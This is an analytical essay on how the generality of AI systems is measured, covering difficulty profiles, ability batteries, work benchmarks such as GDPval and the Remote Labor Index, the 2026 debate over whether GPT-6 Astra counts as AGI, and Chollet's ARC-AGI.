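In the first four rows, difficulty comes from the problems themselves, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember. In the last four, it comes from how well other test-takers or a reference group did. This probably helps explain the higher averages, because if a problem counts as hard when few systems solve it, most systems fail at hard problems by definition.

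In the maze test, people had to collect as many yellow dots as possible on a route through a lattice. The difficulty of the 23 mazes depended on their size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. About 13 per cent of the people had a normalised generality below 0, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots or staying in the middle. Because each person did only 23 mazes, a few careless mistakes could also have had this effect.

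No factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance in the maze scores, so there was no meaningful general factor, yet some individuals were very general. Even in a population of perfect generalists, scores on different problems won't correlate perfectly. Suppose three people take an easy, a medium and a hard problem. One solves only the easy problem, another solves the easy and medium ones, and the third solves all three. Each is fully general, but scores on the medium and hard problems correlate at only 0.5.

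The letter series are a better test of whether the measure detects specialisation, because the researchers knew how some of the programs worked. Test-takers had to continue a series of letters or fill a gap in one. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of this kind but failed at simple series with other patterns. MagicHaskeller, a program that learns rules from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range in both capability and generality. Programs that gave the same letter every time had very low capability and mostly low generality.

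For object recognition, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used data in which people, five macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture and chose which of two objects it had contained. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. People and macaques were right more than 60 per cent of the time on all the least distorted pictures, but no network was. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but this comes from only eight groups over a narrow range of difficulty, and the researchers say the experiment's design may have caused it.

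The rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, up to a total of 72. Researchers often score this test by counting a rat's correct choices before its first mistake, which assumes that it can remember a fixed number of smells and fails beyond that. But most of the rats' performance profiles were almost flat, with a slight decline that began early and continued, rather than a sudden drop at a limit, so the number of correct choices before the first mistake is partly luck.

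People weren't always the most general. On a test made of simple artificial environments, a group of basic learning programs was about as capable as a group of people, but more general. All the AI systems in these studies are much older than current LLMs, so the results are poor evidence about how people compare with AI today.

If a version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns held for individuals, the correlations in the last column would be negative. Of the correlations from the paper's thirteen analyses, ten were positive and three were negative. The only sizeable negative one was −0.32, for programs that classify flowers. So there is little sign that systems become less general as they become more capable. This doesn't refute the original law, which is about groups.

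Most of these tests contain only one kind of problem, though. The person with the highest score on the mazes has shown that they can solve all sorts of mazes up to some difficulty. A chess engine tested only on chess problems could have a normalised generality close to +1, even though it can do nothing but play chess. To measure breadth across mazes, letter series and smells, researchers would have to put them on one scale of difficulty and decide, for example, how large a maze must be to be as hard as remembering thirty smells.

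### Whose difficulty?

The main objection to the method is that its results depend on the scale of difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend in poor light is easy for people and was for decades very hard for machines. Suppose the machine scale is the reverse of the human scale, so that a problem rated 1 for people is rated 4 for machines. The savant, which solves everything from 2 to 5 on the human scale, then solves everything from 0 to 3 on the machine scale. Its normalised generality changes from −1 to +1, and the generalist's from +1 to −1, although neither system's abilities have changed.

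Two real scales are unlikely to be so perfectly opposed, but the paper has its own example in the flower classifiers, 419 programs that assign 150 irises to three species from the lengths and widths of their petals and sepals. A flower's difficulty can be measured by counting how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. On that scale, the more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. Difficulty can also be measured by counting the tests a decision tree needs to classify the flower. On that scale, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program was the most general.

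Another problem with scales based on a population is that they change when the population does. Suppose nine programs can do arithmetic but not geometry, and a tenth can do geometry but not arithmetic. Nine out of ten fail at geometry, so geometry counts as hard and the tenth program looks like a savant. If somebody adds 90 copies of the tenth program, 91 out of 100 fail at arithmetic, so arithmetic counts as hard and the original nine look like savants.

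Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated difficulty from a population in their 2018 study of video games, and warned that their figures might change if the set of systems did. The 2021 paper also uses such scales where nothing better is available. For two computer chess championships, it takes the opponent's final score as the difficulty of a game. (Its figures for chess are hard to use. The summary gives an average generality of 0.73 for the 2005 championship and 0.41 for the one in 2015, but the description of the charts has 2015 as the higher.)

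Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the choice of scale now matters a lot. They recommend scales based on the problems themselves, such as the number of elements, the amount of distortion or the resources a solution needs. A test should also range from problems so easy that every system solves them to problems so hard that none does. If difficulty can only be measured from a population's results, researchers can fix the scale once and apply it to individuals outside that population, so that adding copies later makes no difference.

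They also suggest that a universal scale of difficulty may be possible, based on Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that produces the answer with the time the program takes to run. Levin's Kt predicted fairly well which letter series people would fail, although nobody had adjusted it to fit people. The 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. These results are some evidence that people and programs can share a scale, at least for simple patterns. Nobody knows how to calculate Levin's Kt for tasks such as cooking a meal or answering a question about tenancy law.

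A difficulty scale can be wrong even when it is based on the problems themselves. The rats' flat profiles might mean that their memory for smells is patchy, or that the number of smells has little to do with what makes a choice hard for a rat. Some smells may be easier to confuse than others, for example. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe average generality as indicating how much of a population's behaviour the difficulty scale explains. A low score can therefore result from the rats' abilities or from the choice of scale, and the profile alone is not enough to tell which.

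A difficulty scale has to be justified by something other than the results of the system being tested. Otherwise, someone could give every multiplication of even numbers a difficulty of 1 and every other multiplication a difficulty of 5, and a calculator that handles only even numbers would count as fully general. A comparison between systems also has to use the same scale for all of them.

### Generality without intelligence

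Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. They compare LLMs' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles weren't necessarily the ones people preferred, or the ones that did best at practical tasks such as picking out names from a text.

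Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. The first, generality, is that a system should do well at a broad range of tasks. The second, stability, is that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters. The third, realism, is that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality, because researchers can record how widely a system succeeds without assuming anything about why. Like Thomson, they hold that tasks with overlapping demands can have correlated scores without a single hidden ability.

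This is convincing as far as it concerns describing what a system has done. The mathematics is less so. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over all tasks, which would give the generalist, the patchy system and the savant the same score. They then point out, correctly, that an average can't distinguish a system that fails only at trivial tasks from one that fails only at the hardest, and they redefine generality as the reciprocal of spread. They credit the 2021 paper, but their formula for spread is different:

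**S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh**

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the system's successes. The formula measures how widely the successes are scattered around that average, wherever it lies. The generalist's successes run from 0 to 3 and the savant's from 2 to 5, so both have a spread of 1.5 and the same generality. The formula also gives a system a lower generality as it improves. A system that solves everything up to 1 has a generality of 3.5, and one that solves everything up to 10 has a generality of 0.11. With the 2021 formula, both of these systems have a spread of 0.

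Dhar and colleagues also claim that, for a given number of questions per task, testing a model on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its overall performance by a factor of √n. More tasks do help, but their final formula wrongly implies that enough questions on a few tasks can make the error as small as one likes. Suppose a model scores 100% on half of all tasks and 0% on the rest. An estimate based on four randomly chosen tasks, with a million questions each, would still typically be off by about 25 percentage points.

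Like the other task-based definitions, their proposal needs someone to choose and weight the tasks. They also say that there is no practical gain in assuming intelligence, but that depends on what an evaluation is for. A hospital considering a model wants to know how the model will do on cases nobody has tested, which requires some assumption about what different tasks have in common.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

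One way to link different tasks is to rate each for the abilities it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scale of difficulty with eighteen scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

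Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has a written description of every level with examples. In a well-known test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used the LLM GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks based on the descriptions, and checked a portion of its ratings against people's.

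They then tested 15 LLMs on the questions. For each model, they plotted success against the level of demand on each scale and summarised each of the eighteen curves as an ability level. In their simplified example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the task demands level 4 in the second ability, where the model has only level 2. A single percentage, such as a score of 79.8 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, doesn't show which questions a model is likely to fail or why.

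Models' levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on their size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, had higher levels in logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks require abilities they aren't supposed to test, or have no questions at some levels of the ability they are supposed to test.

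Questions are often made harder by adding more work, which has its own scale. If a question consists of ten simple additions and the answer counts only if all ten are right, a model that gets each addition right 95 per cent of the time will pass only about 60 per cent of the time. On a single scale of difficulty, this would look like a limit on the model's arithmetic. With separate scales, the question is rated higher for the amount of work but still low for arithmetic.

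This approach answers part of the objection about scales. The ratings come from the questions and the written descriptions, so neither the ratings nor a model's profile depends on which other models took the test, unlike the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. But people chose the eighteen abilities, drawing on research into human and animal minds as well as AI, and a question may be hard for an LLM for reasons that aren't on the list. For example, LLMs have had trouble counting the letters in a word, which takes very little reasoning or knowledge, partly because they process text in chunks longer than a letter.

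Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by training a simple program to predict, from a question's demands, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Its predictions were better than those of programs that used the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks that weren't used in its training. So the ratings contain information about what makes questions hard for LLMs. Successful prediction isn't evidence of generality, though, because such a program could just as well learn that the savant fails every easy question. Generality has to be judged from the curves, which must start high and fall as demands increase if the system is general.

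In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues say that properly distinguishing generality from capability requires defining capabilities against demands or difficulties, and that their profiles could be used to do this. A steep curve on the reasoning scale would mean that a model handles nearly every question up to some level of reasoning, whatever the subject. That is closer to breadth than a steep curve for mazes, because the questions come from 63 different tasks. This approach would still leave open how to combine eighteen curves into one figure when a model's abilities are uneven.

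Other researchers have begun to use the scales to make testing cheaper. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on sixteen of them to select a small set of questions that can stand in for a much larger benchmark. For the strongest current models, the top of the scales may be a bigger problem than cost. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the published ratings group together everything from level 5 upwards. If a model solved nearly all the questions in that group, its curve would never fall, so it wouldn't show how capable the model is or how evenly it would fail at harder questions.

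## Breadth measured by ability batteries and by real work

Some researchers measure an AI system's breadth by testing it on a list of human mental abilities. Others give it work that people do for money, or study what people use it for. Like difficulty profiles, these methods describe one system at a time, but someone must decide what to list and how to add up the results before any of them yields a figure for breadth.

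### Ten abilities

The best-known ability battery for AI comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and level of performance. Their battery covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which combines Carroll's hierarchy of abilities with Cattell and Horn's work, and which most modern IQ tests follow. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

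| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
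| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of memory storage, which covers linking new things together, remembering the gist of a story and recalling something exactly after a delay. It also scored zero on avoiding hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), on visual reasoning, and on seven of the ten tests of speed.

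The points within an ability are quite uneven. Planning, keeping a musical beat and "adaptation" are worth one point each. GPT-5 failed the adaptation test, in which the system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards by being told only whether each choice was right. This is one of the few parts of the battery that test adaptability directly, so a system could be very poor at learning new rules and lose almost no points.

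Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may disagree.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses scores from the 2025 paper. Newer models would probably score above 57, but how far above is hard to guess, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

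### Adding up the scores

Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 81 per cent. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is 0 because one score is 0. The table compares this system with one that scores 60 per cent on all ten.

| Rule | Nine at 90, one at 0 | Ten at 60 |
|---|---|---|
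| Arithmetic mean | 81 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 60 |
| Number of abilities at 80 or above | 9 | 0 |

The first system ranks higher under two of these rules and lower under the other two. The rules give the same result only for systems that score the same on everything, including a system with full marks. The choice of rule therefore affects claims about how close a model is to AGI, but not the definition of AGI as 100 per cent.

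Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten scores but warn that it can mislead. A system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting each score alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

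**M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)**

The s values are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far high scores can compensate for low ones. When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates M for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He used an earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58.

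| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because the model scored 0 for memory storage. The table shows 16 because Fourati replaces every 0 with a floor of one millionth to keep the formulas from breaking down. The choice of floor has a large effect on the mean, even though no test of a model's memory could distinguish one millionth from one thousandth or one trillionth. If full marks count as 1, the scores in the first table give a geometric mean of 31 per cent with a floor of one thousandth, 15 per cent with one millionth, and 4 per cent with one trillionth.

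Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean, again using the scores in the first table, would rise from 15 to 54.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. He uses a different benchmark for GPT-4. These comparisons are weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on unrelated scales, and choosing puzzles of a different difficulty or a different range of p could bring the figures closer together.

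The way the list divides abilities matters as much as the formula. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, had earlier listed long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If we merge the two again, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 20 for long-term memory, or 20 per cent, and no longer has a zero for any ability. Its arithmetic mean over the nine remaining abilities is 61, close to the earlier figure, but the same model's geometric mean rises from 0 to 54.

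Fourati is right that one missing ability can cripple a system, but the effect depends on which ability is missing. Someone deaf from birth might score close to 0 on auditory processing, but that wouldn't mean she has almost no general intelligence. An operation in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of new events. His IQ stayed above average, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't distinguish these cases.

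### Human abilities in a machine

Psychologists built the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model largely by factor analysis, so it misses abilities that nearly everyone has to the same degree. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding easy questions about common sense, everyday pictures and other people's beliefs. But they still group abilities as the model does, and a test that represents a group of skills in people may not represent the same skills in a machine.

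GPT-5, for example, earned all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes hearing whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who can write down a whole lecture can almost certainly hear a rhyme, so a psychologist could safely skip the second test. GPT-5 also earned full marks in geometry but none for visual reasoning, such as rotating a shape mentally. In people, these skills are usually at least loosely correlated. But a model may have learned geometry mainly from text, in which case its geometry score is weak evidence of how well it handles pictures.

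*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the psychological theory behind the tests from the choices made in using it to define AGI. Psychologists developed the theory independently of any question about AI, which counts in its favour. The people who define AGI choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what standard to set. They need to disclose those choices, which a century of research on people doesn't validate.

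McGrew's list had sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. This excludes a lot of what people can do. Robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds another generality score from the same psychological model, but adds a domain for the senses and movement. It leaves memory and speed to a separate measure, so GPT-5's worst ability would not affect its generality score.

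Both lists also lack things that people rarely fail at. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business that a model has to run for a long time. In the original 2025 study, every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of failures and never recovered. Filling up the context window, the text that a model can work with at once, didn't seem to be the cause. IQ tests don't measure whether someone can keep running a small business sensibly after a late delivery, presumably because an adult who can do the rest of the test can usually do that too.

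Evaluators must also decide whether to give credit for workarounds. Engineers can compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting a huge amount of text in its context window, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" and say that they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets. If a model with good notes can do everything that a person with a good memory can do, it seems unreasonable to mark it down. Testing the whole system on long tasks would show whether the notes are good enough.

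### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which a Google DeepMind team including Shane Legg published in March 2026, recommends testing the system as a whole, because developers don't always disclose how its parts work and the core model may be impossible to separate from its tools. The team admits that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The people who provide the human scores should have the same tools and instructions as the system.

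The framework has ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as realising that an answer is only a guess. Executive functions include planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones. The team drew on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as test scores, so the list includes abilities that IQ tests barely measure. Attention, learning and metacognition are not separate abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

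Testers would give the system several private tasks for each faculty, in different formats, and an independent group would check the results. The testers would also assess a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. The scores would form a profile of ten percentiles with no overall average, which avoids having to choose a mean.

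The team suggests that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. They describe such a system as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. The positive manifold in human abilities therefore affects how demanding this standard is, even though it isn't a property of the machine.

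*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a way to measure breadth, but its profiles are all hypothetical because good tests don't yet exist for many of the abilities it lists. According to its launch announcement, the largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for outsiders who could design tests for those five.

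### What people use AI for

Records of use show what people do with a system, so they seem to offer a quicker way to measure its breadth. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched more than four million conversations with Claude to a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 per cent of occupations, and for at least three-quarters in only about 4 per cent. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users by July 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80 per cent of its conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing.

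These figures show that LLMs are useful in many places, but they can't establish wide competence. They include conversations whether or not the answers were good. People also choose what to ask, and they soon stop asking for things a model does badly. And the user often does the hard part, by defining the problem and discarding bad drafts.

Usage records can also make a system look broader than it is, because a single skill can be useful across the whole economy. A program that could only improve the wording of emails would have records covering hundreds of occupations, since nurses, surveyors, estate agents and judges all write emails. It would resemble the coffee robot from earlier, which could work in any kitchen but made only coffee. The records can also understate a model's breadth. For example, a hospital might ban a model that would have been good at its paperwork.

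### Paid work

A better test is to give systems real work and have someone judge the result. *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, covers 44 mainly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of these, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

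The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI systems on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architecture, animation, video games and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system in the original study produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects.

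| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a task from someone's job | a whole freelance project |
| Number | 1,320 tasks, 220 in the main comparison | 240 projects |
| Coverage | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Standard | at least as good as an expert's version | acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best result in the 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both results come from the same autumn and are supposed to describe economically valuable work. They differ partly because the freelance projects more often need pictures, sound or three-dimensional models. Size probably matters too, as it did for the question made up of ten additions, because a system can be reasonably good at nearly every part of a job and still almost never complete the whole. If a system does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 70 per cent of the time, and one bad part is enough for a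 rejection, the client will accept fewer than 3 per cent of the projects.

Both studies leave out physical jobs, and neither tests whether a system can keep a client happy for months or notice a problem nobody asked it to look for. GDPval also gives the system a clear assignment with the relevant files attached, while in many jobs working out what needs to be done takes longer than doing it.

Results for newer models on other work benchmarks are also mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for its predecessor. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports these figures. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step workflows.

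Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without considering the consequences, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first four months, so the loss proves little. The mistakes are more interesting, because neither an ability battery nor a set of self-contained tasks would reveal mistakes like these.

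### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that people would look back on this as about the time AGI was created. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman answered, according to Huxiu, that the term was now more of a guiding idea and no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which reaching AGI had once had contractual consequences. Three days later, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, only four years after ChatGPT, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

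OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra's scores on office tasks don't show that it meets this standard. They don't quite rule it out either, because a score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench can't be compared with human performance unless people attempt the same tasks. The word "most" is a difficulty for Brockman because a great deal of economically valuable work is physical, and nothing in Astra's results suggests that it could drive a bus or look after a toddler.

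AGI Society compared Astra against many published proposals for testing general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to robots that attend university. It found no generally accepted test, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't account for. Astra's strongest result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but the organisation behind it warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

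The list also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on for a bet. They considered success at eight of the ten strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks vary widely, from following the plot of a new film to writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, but some call for Oscar-calibre screenplays, Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries. The test mostly measures capability rather than breadth, because hardly any person could do eight of the tasks, and a system as broad as any person could still fail.

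At the other extreme, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra meets the definition of early AGI that Forrester had published 13 months before. That definition requires systems to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision. This may be a sensible milestone for a business planning its budget, but a system can meet it in a single domain, so it doesn't require generality.

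Huxiu's article argues that AGI isn't here because its arrival would have ended the dispute over whether it exists. This would be a good argument if everyone meant the same thing by AGI. But the article also points out that OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, François Chollet by learning efficiency and DeepMind by a cognitive profile. People with such different definitions could disagree about whether a machine is AGI even if they knew exactly what it could do.

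*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature* published before Astra, makes the most careful case that AI is already broad enough. In it, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth, with human beings as the clearest examples. They say it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has, or a mind that works like ours. They point out that in one version of Turing's test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. They also consider it irrelevant that LLMs need far more examples than people do to learn, because how a system acquired an ability doesn't affect whether it has it.

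This last point seems right about breadth, and it answers Bach's complaint about training on the whole Internet. Chen and colleagues are also right that critics often hold machines to standards no individual person could meet.

Chen and colleagues' argument is weakest where it calls the evidence "sufficient", because most of that evidence comes from conversation, examinations and problems that a system can finish in one sitting. The zeros in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery and the failed freelance projects come from other kinds of tasks, and someone who gives those more weight can accept all of Chen and colleagues' facts and still reject their conclusion. Chen and colleagues could reply that Molaison, who also couldn't store new memories, was plainly intelligent. But Molaison couldn't live independently, and the standard in OpenAI's Charter is a system that outperforms people at most valuable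 work without constant help. A machine could easily meet Chen and colleagues' standard for generality while falling far short of the Charter's.

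## Experiments with unfamiliar tasks

A high score on an ability battery or a work benchmark doesn't show how much preparation it took. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* to address this problem. Developers who know a task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it, either with training data or by building in their own knowledge, but that system may be helpless at anything else. Chollet therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

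People seldom need this distinction when they judge one another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could presumably learn other things too. A chess engine's strength is evidence only of its programmers' ability to learn. Chollet also mentions ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Thomas Evans, who wrote it, had studied the puzzles and programmed a way of solving them, so the puzzles in effect tested his ability.

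### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet's definition depends on four things besides skill:

- Scope is the set of tasks over which someone wants to measure a system.
- Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training.
- Experience is what it learns from practising the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the practice examples show.

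Leaving out some weights, his measure is the average of this quantity over the tasks in the scope:

**skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)**

Suppose two systems both master a new puzzle, so each has a skill of 1 and an ordinary benchmark would give them the same mark. The puzzle has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first system starts with priors worth 0.1 and needs experience worth 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second starts with priors worth 0.5 and needs experience worth 0.7, so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7), or 0.5.

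Those figures are invented, because nobody can calculate real ones. Chollet defines the quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can compute. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, criticise his framework for having no numerical measure of generalisation difficulty. They propose one that compares the program a system writes with a known solution, but this requires every task to have a known solution in their programming language.

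The definition combines adaptability (efficiency) with generality (scope), but it does not set the scope. Chollet chooses the range of tasks that people can encounter, and he considers competence at every task in the universe an unreasonable goal.

Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. In local generalisation, a system handles new cases of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen. In broad generalisation, it handles situations nobody foresaw within one area of activity, like a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen. In extreme generalisation, it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 he thought that only people, and possibly some animals, could do this.

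A task can be new to a system without being new to its developers. If a programmer has seen a set of puzzles and writes rules for solving them, the program's success reflects the programmer's preparation, even if the puzzles were never given to the program before. Chollet's stricter standard, "developer-aware generalization", requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Adding tasks to a public benchmark doesn't meet this standard, because developers can prepare for those too.

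### Games without instructions

The first ARC-AGI benchmark, from 2019, consisted of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker saw a few pairs of grids and had to work out the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, had the same format but harder rules. In both, the test-taker received all the information at once and knew what kind of answer to give.

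The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark made of games. A game proceeds like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours.
2. It presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or selects a square. Nobody tells it what any of these actions will do.
3. The game responds, and then nothing changes until the player acts again, so quick reactions don't help.
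4. A level ends when the player meets a condition for winning, which it also has to discover.
5. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player who passed the first level by luck will usually get stuck.

AI models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. They therefore have to infer what counts as winning, much as a rat has to find out which lever the experimenter wants it to press.

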